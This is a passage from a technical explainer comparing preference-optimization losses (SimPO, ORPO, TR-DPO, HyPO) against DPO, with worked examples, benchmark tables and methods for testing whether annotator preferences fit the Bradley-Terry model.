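The first term is the reward of the chosen response, which is β times its average log-probability per token. The second is the same quantity for the rejected response. The last term, γ, is a target margin, so the chosen response's reward has to exceed the rejected response's by γ before the predicted preference reaches 50%. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 and a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The β is high for the same reason as in length-averaged DPO, but it no longer measures closeness to a particular model.

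Averaging the log-probability over tokens corrects for length, as the reference model did, but no term in the loss limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. To limit drift, Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they know. In their tests, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small.

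ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed to replace both supervised fine-tuning and DPO with one stage, uses imitation as its anchor. They had noticed that supervised training on chosen responses alone raised the probability of rejected ones almost as much. So they kept the supervised loss and added a small penalty:

L = E[ −log p(y_c|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_c|x) − log odds(y_r|x) ) ]

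Here p(y|x) is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and odds(y|x) = p/(1 − p). The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The second decreases as the odds of the chosen response grow relative to those of the rejected one, and λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the supervised term dominates. *RainbowPO* (2024) identifies this term as ORPO's regularizer. It keeps the policy close to the chosen responses in the dataset, which is a poor constraint if the model already writes better ones.

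Both losses can rank responses differently than total log-probability does. Suppose the chosen response in the earlier example has 250 tokens and a log-probability of −205 under the policy, while the rejected one has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −200. The rejected response still has the higher total by 5, but the chosen response has the higher average per token, at −0.82 compared with −1.00.

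- SimPO, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, computes 2 · 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.14 and a loss of 0.77. The policy ranks the pair correctly by SimPO's standard but has not reached the target margin.
- ORPO converts the averages into p values of 0.440 and 0.368 and odds of 0.787 and 0.582. The supervised term is 0.82 and the odds term 0.55. With λ = 0.1 the total is 0.88, and 94% of it comes from imitation.

### SimPO's lead over DPO

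Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two model families. The "base" models first received supervised fine-tuning on a public dataset. The "instruct" models were finished chat models, and their preference pairs came from their own responses. Each cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical problems. A language model judges both benchmarks.

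| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 / 10.4 | 21.5 / 16.6 | 14.7 / 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 / 16.3 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 / 15.9 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 12.2 / 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |

SimPO beat DPO on both benchmarks in all four cases, but the two methods scored the same in every case on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge. Meng and colleagues attribute the ties to MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions and separates methods poorly.

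In SimPO's ablation, removing length normalization lowered the Mistral base model's score from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. The Mistral instruct model's score fell from 32.1 to 19.1. Setting γ to zero lowered the scores less, to 16.8 for the base model and 30.9 for the instruct model. Removing the reference model is therefore not an improvement in itself, and SimPO's advantage depends on length normalization.

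Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that SimPO could in principle hack its reward, reaching a low loss while the text degenerates, because it has no explicit tie to a reference model. A falling SimPO loss is thus even weaker evidence of progress than a falling DPO loss, so text sampled from the policy needs to be checked regularly.

### A small loss from dropping the reference

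By contrast, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov report in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (ICML 2025) that dropping the reference model makes the policy slightly but consistently worse. In their theory, the reference is one possible "base policy" against which a loss measures log-probabilities. Using the supervised model as the base gives a sensible target, the KL-regularized optimum from which DPO is derived. A uniform base changes that target.

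The experiment used a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts. It was trained with and without the reference model, in each case using both DPO's logistic loss and a squared loss, (βz − 1)². Here z is the chosen response's lead over the rejected response, measured relative to the reference model if there is one. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries.

Under the squared loss, the version with the reference model was better throughout. Under the logistic loss, which DPO uses, the evidence is less clear. Both versions had similar win rates against the starting model, peaking after about 2,000 steps and then collapsing. In direct comparisons, the judge slightly preferred the version without a reference model early on and clearly preferred the version with one after about 5,000 steps, by which time both wrote bad summaries. The choice of loss mattered far more than the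 reference model. The squared loss is lowest at a lead of 1/β and penalizes anything larger, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as the lead grows. By the end of training, the average lead was about 73 under the logistic loss and below 5 under the squared loss.

These results conflict less with SimPO's than they seem to, because Agarwal and colleagues tested neither length normalization nor a target margin, and their theory does not cover SimPO's averaging. The closest match in the SimPO experiments is the ablation without length normalization, which also did worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues' test without a reference model gave a similar result. All three suggest that simply deleting the reference terms hurts performance. Whether SimPO's replacements more than make up for this depends on the task, and averaging probably helps less with summaries, which vary less in length than chat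 answers.

### How much is tuning?

Published scores for the same method vary enough to hide or create a lead. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SimPO comparison in closely matching setups. Its Mistral base model trained with DPO scored 22.6 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the 21.5 that Meng and colleagues had reported for SimPO. SimPO's score also rose in the rerun, to 27.3, and SimPO stayed ahead of DPO in all four setups.

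ORPO's original results depend even more on the baseline. Hong and colleagues reported an AlpacaEval 2 score of 6.35% for the small model Phi-2 with ORPO, against 0.78% with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their DPO version of Llama 2 7B wrote text that they could not evaluate, which suggests a failed run more than a limit of DPO. Their ORPO version of Mistral scored 12.20%, ahead of the 10.99% of Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1. When Liu and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO at β = 0.01, DPO scored higher, with 16.25 against 14.7 for ORPO.

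In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same supervised starting point and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Most of the differences between methods disappeared. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama won 91.2% of comparisons after DPO, 91.6% after SimPO and 90.2% after ORPO. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0% after DPO, 21.5% after SimPO and 20.9% after ORPO, with confidence intervals of about two points either way. Using a reference model made no consistent difference. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it mattered more whether the loss compared the two responses or scored each separately.

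ORPO was competitive in this test only after the researchers moved the supervised loss into a separate stage before preference training and added a β to the odds term. In an earlier test of the first change alone, Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with the original one-stage ORPO, 24.1% with two stages and 23.4% with DPO. The higher ORPO score therefore required giving up single-stage training, which was the method's main attraction.

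The reference model helped when supervised data was scarce. After supervised training on 1% to 5% of a 208,000-example dataset, DPO and a related method that also uses a reference model did better than SimPO and ORPO. With about 10% of the data, all methods came within 5% of their best scores.

Together, these studies give little reason to expect a large gain from switching from well-tuned DPO to SimPO. SimPO is still a reasonable choice for chat data with responses of very different lengths, or when newly sampled data makes it impossible to cache the reference model's log-probabilities. The fairest comparison would be with DPO that uses the same length averaging and target margin. Some recent open models already use a length-averaged DPO loss, which explains their high β values.

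### Choosing a stronger reference model

In DPO, the reference model can differ from the starting policy. The optimal policy is the reference distribution reweighted by reward, so a better reference model gives the policy a better distribution to move toward. Liu and colleagues kept the same weaker starting models for the policy but tested two stronger chat models as references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct.

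The results depended on how well the reference model matched the policy. The Mistral policy's best score was 16.25 with its own starting point as the reference. Using Mistral Instruct instead raised it to 20.25, but using the much stronger Llama 3 lowered it to 15.37. Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2, and its best score rose from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama 3 as the reference. With Mistral Instruct it fell to 7.85, which is lower than the model scored before DPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that shared architecture or pretraining data makes a reference compatible, but they have no test for compatibility. The models don't need to share a tokenizer, since Llama 3 and Tulu 2 use different ones and DPO needs only the total log-probability of each response.

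With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1.0, a hundred times higher than when the Mistral policy's own starting point was the reference. At that setting, training mostly pulls the policy toward the reference. Mistral Instruct scored 20.55, slightly more than the policy trained with it as the reference, so anyone who can use such a model has reason to consider training it directly first. A strong reference makes more sense when it is too large to deploy, though the one large model in these experiments helped only a little.

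Even a better reference model ranks many pairs in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues measured d_ref on UltraFeedback for a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO, and the model still favored the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

### Updating the reference during training

Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference model from the policy during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) propose two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update, made after each step, sets the reference weights to α times the policy's weights plus 1 − α times the old reference weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for TRL that combines the two by mixing the weights at fixed intervals.

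In the running example, a hard update when the policy's lead is −5 also sets d_ref to −5. The loss rises from 0.20 back to 0.693, and the gradient factor returns from 0.18 to 0.5. If training then raises the lead by another 15, the policy favors the chosen response by 10. An increase in the loss after a hard update is therefore normal.

Each update also loosens the tie to the original model. If training converged fully both before and after one update, training with β = 0.1 would give the same result as a single run with β = 0.05, because the policy would apply the same reward twice. Real training stops much earlier, and the TR-DPO experiments suggest that the two methods then give different results. Pythia 2.8B models trained with TR-DPO received better ratings for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness than DPO models at the same large KL divergence from the original model. Gorbatovski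 and colleagues conclude that lowering β alone is not enough.

The largest gains were on Llama 3 8B. After supervised fine-tuning of the base model, DPO scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, TR-DPO with soft updates 27.3% and TR-DPO with hard updates 27.7%. The DPO score comes from the SimPO paper, not a new run. When Yuan and colleagues trained both methods, the gap was slightly smaller, with DPO at 24.3% and TR-DPO at 31.8%. On Mistral 7B the gap was only 1 to 2 points. Results with Pythia models were mixed, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates lost to DPO more often than it won in dialogue and summarization.

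TR-DPO adds α or τ to the settings that need tuning, and the best values vary widely. An interval of 512 steps worked well for Pythia, while the Llama experiments used 32. Long intervals may not suit small datasets, because training could end before the first update. TR-DPO also changes the reference model during training, so its log-probabilities can't be cached for the whole run.

### Ignoring the reference where it favors the rejected response

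Yuan and colleagues' own method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, keeps the reference model fixed but treats its lead as zero whenever that lead is negative:

L = −E[ log σ( β( d_θ − max(0, d_ref) ) ) ]

This method addresses "premature satisfaction", the paper's term for DPO reducing its push on a pair before the policy has ranked it correctly. In the running example, max(0, −20) is 0, so when the policy's lead is −5, the loss is −log σ(0.1 · (−5)) = 0.97. The table compares the methods on this pair at that lead.

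| Method | Reference lead used | Input to σ | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −20 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| TR-DPO, just after a hard update | −5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| HyPO | 0 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

HyPO's gradient factor on this pair is more than three times DPO's. When the reference model already favors the chosen response, the two methods are identical. For example, if the reference's lead is 20 and the policy's is 25, both methods have a gradient factor of 0.38, compared with 0.08 for the loss without a reference. On every pair, HyPO's gradient factor is at least as large as that of DPO or the reference-free loss, so it restrains the policy less than DPO does, although it was proposed as a way to keep DPO's stability.

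The best-controlled test trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and HyPO from the same checkpoint and with the same settings. The HyPO policy ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO policy, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons. Training time differed by about 1%. HyPO uses the same two reference log-probabilities per pair as DPO, so a developer can reuse an existing cache.

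Yuan and colleagues' main AlpacaEval 2 results show a much larger advantage:

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

But the HyPO models in this table also had a SimPO-trained reference model and a target margin of 10, which gave them two further advantages. Across the two Llama models, HyPO beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points with these additions and 4.7 points without them, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the gain. The search for DPO's settings also covered only two values of β and two learning rates, and nobody has yet tested HyPO with as broad a search as the one that erased most of SimPO's lead.

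HyPO follows the label whenever the reference model favors the rejected response. If the label is wrong, HyPO trains harder on the mistake than DPO would, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also decided against length normalization because it is sensitive to its settings. Without it, a reference model can favor the rejected response just because the chosen one is longer, and HyPO would treat that as an error to correct. Before using HyPO, a developer should read a sample of the pairs with the most negative d_ref to check whether the labels are right and whether length explains the reference model's preference.

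## Testing whether preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model

SimPO, ORPO and HyPO change or drop DPO's reference model but keep its Bradley-Terry assumption. They also predict a choice from the difference between two scores, so they can fit only preferences that one score per response can explain. Developers can test whether their annotators' preferences meet this condition, but the test needs repeated labels on at least three responses to the same prompt, which most preference datasets lack.

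### The triangle condition

Write f(A, B) for the log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, f(A, B) = r(A) − r(B). Going around any three responses, every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the log-odds must cancel:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

Conversely, if the sum is zero for all triples, the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. If C has a score of 0 and every other response's score is its log-odds of beating C, the differences between these scores equal the log-odds for all the other pairs.

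| Preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 |
| Consistent order | 80% | 80% | 85% | 1.04 |
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | 80% | 94% | 0 |

In the first row, most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can produce that cycle. The second row has a clear order, with A first and C last, but it still violates the model. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 94% of the time. Checking that preferences are transitive is therefore not enough to show that they fit the model.

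### What a violation costs

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the condition into a measure they call the triangle-curl, I. It is the average squared sum around the triangle for three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The average is over both draws and prompts, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

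They use it to bound the excess loss, which is the gap between the DPO loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including one that looks at both responses together:

excess loss ≤ (1/8) · (squared error in representing the best scores) + I/24

The best scores here are each response's average log-odds against a random alternative. The differences between these scores approximate the true log-odds with a mean squared error of I/3. Because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, an error in log-odds raises the expected loss by at most one eighth of its square. The average increase is therefore at most I/24.

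Suppose the three responses in the table are equally likely. Three independent draws are all different in 2/9 of cases, and the sum is zero in the rest. For the cycle, I is 2/9 · 2.54², or about 1.4, and the bound is about 0.06 nats (the unit for a loss that uses natural logarithms). For the consistent order, I is 0.24 and the bound is about 0.01 nats.

The exact values are 0.055 and 0.006, but these averages include draws that compare a response with itself. Over pairs of different responses only, the model's loss on the cycle is 0.082 nats above the lowest achievable. The best scores for the cycle are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and its loss stays at 0.693, while predicting the true rates would give 0.611. Annotators with no preferences would also produce a loss of 0.693, so one can't tell a cycle from indifference by looking at the training curve.

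When the preferences follow a consistent order, the best Bradley-Terry fit raises the average loss by only 0.009 nats. It predicts rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, while the actual rates are 80%, 80% and 85%. Each prediction is off by five points but still identifies the majority preference correctly.

Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of δ²·I/6, provided that all true and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. The bound is about 0.02 for the cycle and 0.0004 for the consistent order. The second figure is far below the actual value, so the bound is more useful for proving that the loss has a floor than for estimating it.

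### Why a larger network does not remove the error

A larger network shrinks the first term of the upper bound because it can represent the best scores more accurately. It doesn't change I, which depends only on the preferences. Score differences add up to zero around every triangle, no matter how the network computes the scores. More data doesn't change I either, because it reduces only the estimation error. Wills and colleagues prove this for a standard type of network that outputs scores. A real policy may also be unable to represent some scores.

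Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the same triangle condition for reward models and extend their analysis to DPO. They split the excess loss into the information lost when a model treats different responses as identical and the error from forcing the remaining preferences into scores. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates responses that form cycles. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Adding detail should not raise the best achievable loss, because the scores need not use it, so the increase beyond that level probably comes from fitting the scores to limited data.

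The excess loss measures how well a model predicts preferences. Wills and colleagues use it to bound prediction accuracy, defined as how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 · excess loss). For the consistent order, the bound allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points, although the actual shortfall is zero. Even perfect accuracy would not guarantee better answers, because both responses can lose probability while the preferred one gains relative to the other.

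### What DPO learns from data that does not fit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of the annotators. For two responses a and b, they divide the number of times a is chosen over b in the data by the number of times b is chosen over a. The Bradley-Terry model fits if and only if this ratio equals h(a)/h(b) for every pair, where h assigns one positive number to each response.

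Preference pairs are guaranteed to fit the Bradley-Terry model if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two sources. The score of a response is then the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the chosen source divided by its probability under the rejected source. The same ratio appears in Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal DPO policy. Pairs built this way by always labeling a strong model's response as chosen and a weak model's as rejected therefore fit the model whatever people would prefer, so a good fit on such data is not evidence about human preferences. When the chosen response is made by editing the rejected one, the two are far from independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for such pairs.

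When the data does not fit, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted rates are closest to the true ones, as measured by the average KL divergence over pairs, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. The result therefore depends on which comparisons a developer collects. In the consistent order, equal numbers of comparisons give predictions of 75%, 75% and 90%. If annotators compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the predictions become 71%, 71% and 86%. This brings the prediction for A and C closer to its true rate but moves the other two further from theirs.

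Pukdee and colleagues experimented with artificial preferences among 16 items. They altered a Bradley-Terry distribution so that it no longer fit the model but kept the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference rates was 2.8 percentage points for the original distribution and 6.6 for the altered one. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so checking whether they had stabilized would not have revealed the poor fit.

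### Margins and connected comparisons

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits, the number of comparisons needed depends on the margins, the differences between true scores. Learned scores put a pair in the right order as long as the error in the margin is smaller than the true margin. Pukdee and colleagues prove an accuracy bound in which the penalty for limited data shrinks as the square of the margin grows.

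It also shrinks as connectivity increases, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores needed at test time. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, no number of labels will show whether A beats C. In data with one pair per prompt, only the network's shared parameters link comparisons across prompts.

In the artificial data, connectivity fell when the rejected responses were nearly all very good or nearly all very bad. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, with new labels from a strong reward model.

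| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its small margins, which supports the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than Anthropic's data with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because its prompts matched the test prompts. Based on only four datasets, connectivity looks more useful for finding gaps in coverage than for ranking datasets.

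### Why one label per pair is not enough

Most DPO datasets contain two responses per prompt and one label. The Bradley-Terry model fits any such prompt, because some score difference matches any choice rate between 0 and 1. Checking whether the scores are consistent across pairs would require comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt. The assumption starts to matter when the policy generalizes to responses that nobody compared.

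Adding a third response and collecting one label for each of the three pairs still isn't enough to test whether preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Each label records a single comparison, and a response that wins only 10% of the time could have won that one. Even a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, doesn't rule out the model, because three equally good responses produce a cycle in 25% of cases.

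Over many prompts, the Bradley-Terry model cannot produce more than 25% cycles, so a share clearly above that would rule it out. The cycle in the first table would produce 37%. The consistent order also violates the model but would produce only 13%, which preferences that fit the model could easily produce too. Single labels would therefore not reveal this kind of violation, however many prompts a developer collected.

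People are not consistent enough for a single label to show how often they would prefer one response to another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A person who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time would also repeat their choice in about 68% of cases.

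### A test with repeated labels

1. Sample prompts and at least three responses to each from the sources that will supply the training data. Have the same pool of annotators label every pair many times, in random order. DPO fits the pooled rates, which can violate the condition even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model.

2. Estimate the sum around each triangle with its uncertainty. If A wins w of n comparisons with B, the estimated log-odds are log[ w/(n − w) ], with a variance of about 1/w + 1/(n − w). The variance of the sum is the total for the three pairs. With 100 labels per pair, observed rates of 80%, 80% and 85% give a sum of 1.04 and a 95% interval from 0.15 to 1.92. An 80% chance of detecting this violation at the 5% significance level takes about 150 labels per pair. The 70% cycle takes about 18.

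3. To combine many triples, subtract the variance from each squared sum before averaging. With 20 labels per pair and rates near 50%, noise alone adds about 0.6 to the squared sum, compared with 1.08 for the real violation in step 2. Treat the average as a rough guide, since Wills and colleagues leave a proper estimator of the triangle-curl to future work.

4. Fit scores to half of the labels for each pair and compare the predicted rates with the other half. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, give a formula for this. For a predicted rate F and w wins in k held-out labels, calculate

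   w(w − 1) / [ k(k − 1) ] − 2F · w/k + F²

For fixed F, the average of the statistic for each pair is the squared difference between the true and predicted rates. Its first term estimates the square of the true rate and needs at least two labels for the pair. The test adds up the values for all pairs, then repeats the calculation on labels simulated from Bradley-Terry models with the same number of comparisons. A result above the 95th percentile of the simulations is evidence against the Bradley-Terry model.

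5. Hold out all labels for some pairs and predict their rates from the remaining pairs. In the consistent order, the fit would predict 94% for A over C from the other two pairs, while annotators chose A 85% of the time. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of language models' film preferences, along with a comparison of the observed share of cycles with two baselines, coin flips and choices simulated from the fitted scores. The second baseline is the more informative, because even badly fitting preferences can produce fewer cycles than coin flips.

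With more labels, a test can detect smaller deviations from the Bradley-Terry model. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that the smallest detectable deviation is proportional to 1/√(nk) when every pair of n items is compared k times. Quadrupling the labels per pair therefore halves this deviation. With enough labels, almost any real preferences will fail the test, so the size of the errors in steps 4 and 5 matters more than statistical significance.

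### Results on human votes

Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, has enough repeated comparisons to test the Bradley-Terry model. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) used its votes on 129 language models. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, adding features computed from separate data could not improve predictions based on the score difference. The features did improve predictions, and they rejected the model with a p-value of 0.001. They also rejected it for all seven games and sports they examined, including chess and tennis.

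But the violation hardly affected prediction. Elo, which keeps one score per chatbot, had an average loss of 0.6607 on upcoming votes. A method that estimates a separate win rate for every pair can represent any cycle, but its loss was slightly higher, at 0.6619. A third method, which gives each chatbot several scores, had a loss of 0.6611. For the card game Hearthstone, the more flexible methods predicted better than Elo, with losses of 0.6853 and 0.6847 compared with Elo's 0.6898.

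Makur and Singh applied the test from step 4 to many random splits of Arena votes. The test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits with only a few of the most frequently compared chatbots, and in about 60% with 21 chatbots. The fit may get worse as more chatbots are added, but the test also becomes more sensitive. Makur and Singh also separated votes by which chatbot's answer came first, so a bias toward one position could contribute to the misfit.

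Both studies treat chatbots as the items being compared and average over prompts. DPO needs the condition to hold for responses to the same prompt, and these results don't show whether it does. One score per chatbot could explain the average win rates even if preferences on individual prompts violate the condition in different directions.

Another test uses choices among more than two responses, such as those Ziegler and colleagues collected by having labelers pick the best of four. The ranking version of DPO assumes Luce's axiom, under which adding an option leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports 138,400 judgments by language models that picked the best of two or three answers. It compared the effect of adding an answer from a closely related model with that of adding one from an unrelated model of similar strength. For the two judges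 that had not helped select the unrelated models, this matched comparison gave a positive effect in 24 of 32 designs, and its interval excluded zero. Developers who turn best-of-several choices into pairs should therefore check them against direct comparisons of two responses.

### Results on AI judges

Language models can label the same pair many times at little cost, but most tests of AI judges count only cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested triples of long answers, excluding those in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons. They found cycles in 4.7% of the remaining triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, compared with a third for random choices. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), between 2% and 11% of all triples of solutions formed cycles, compared with 25% for random choices.

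*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were generally less transitive when the models it compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was less transitive throughout. Pairs of similar responses therefore need more repeated labels, and a judge that works well when responses differ greatly in quality may work less well on these pairs.

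In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The items were jokes, people in moral dilemmas, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. The models compared each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. The paper goes beyond counting cycles by testing strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Any statistical model with one score per item and independent noise satisfies this rule.

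The violations were larger than any such model could explain. The p-values were below 0.01 for every language model and task, even when the wording and order were fixed. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Factual questions also produced violations. DeepSeek-R1 14B was uncertain about Denver's size, and 13.8% of triples that included the city broke the rule, compared with 5.7% of all triples.

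Strong stochastic transitivity is still a weaker test than the triangle condition. The consistent order in the first table passes it because 85% is higher than 80%, so preferences can pass it without fitting the Bradley-Terry model.

Chawla and colleagues also tested the models on pairs left out of the fit. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models usually predicted these pairs at least as well as a single one. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for populations and jokes. Judging jokes is the task most like comparing responses to a prompt, so a developer should measure the gain on their own data before replacing the single score.

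## Training when annotators disagree or preferences form cycles

DPO fits choice rates averaged over all annotators. These averages can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if every annotator follows it. Averaging can also hide strong preferences and produce inconsistencies that no single annotator shows. Nash learning compares responses directly instead of giving each one a single score, while group-aware methods avoid averaging across groups. Both need more data or computation than DPO.

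### What pooling does to preferences

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators compare responses A, B and C. One group's scores are (2, 1, 0) and the other's are (0, 1, 2). The first group prefers A to B 73% of the time and the second 27%, so the pooled rate is 50%. The pooled rates for the other two pairs are also 50%. DPO fits these rates perfectly with three equal scores, as if every annotator were indifferent, so its optimal policy is the unchanged reference model. If that model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, its average score is 1.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

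Pooled preferences from different annotators can also violate the Bradley-Terry model. In the next example, half of the annotators have scores of (4, 2, 0) for three responses, and the other half have no preference among them.

| Comparison | Scores (4, 2, 0) | Scores (0, 0, 0) | Pooled | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 50% | 69% | 65% |
| B over C | 88% | 50% | 69% | 65% |
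| A over C | 98% | 50% | 74% | 78% |

Each group fits the model exactly, but the pooled log-odds around the triangle add up to 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55 instead of zero. With three groups, pooling can create a cycle. If the groups' scores for A, B and C are (6, 3, 0), (0, 6, 3) and (3, 0, 6), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time.

When 70% of the pooled labels favor response A, DPO does not distinguish between every annotator picking A 70% of the time and 70% of annotators always picking it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that a pooled reward cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. That claim is too strong, since full agreement normally produces a larger score difference.

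Some disagreement comes from annotators answering inconsistently rather than from different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the least consistent annotators in a dataset of harm ratings gave the lowest ratings. Taking majority votes from only the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the labels of 17 prompts. Before dividing annotators into groups, a developer should therefore have them repeat some comparisons to check that their choices are stable.

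### How much satisfaction a single score can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility is lost by pooling. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ( b · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)) ). The constant b, which is unrelated to DPO's β, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If users pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6.

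Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy can reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what was possible. Suppose 60% of users get a utility of 0.4 from A and nothing from B, while the other 40% get 1 from B and nothing from A. With b = 4.6, A wins 52% of comparisons, although B has the higher average utility, 0.40 against 0.24. A policy that always writes A has a distortion of 1.67. A wins because the logistic function flattens out, so the minority's much stronger preference hardly increases how often it chooses B.

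More comparisons would not help, because the missing information is not in the labels. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(b) = (b/2) · (1 + e^−b) / (1 − e^−b)

which is 2.34 for b = 4.6. Nash learning achieves this bound, but DPO and RLHF do not. The table gives the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data.

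| Setting | DPO and RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | At most D(b)², or 5.5 for b = 4.6; at least about b when b is large | D(b) |
| KL limit, two responses drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with b | D(b) |
| KL limit, two responses drawn together | No upper limit | D(b) |

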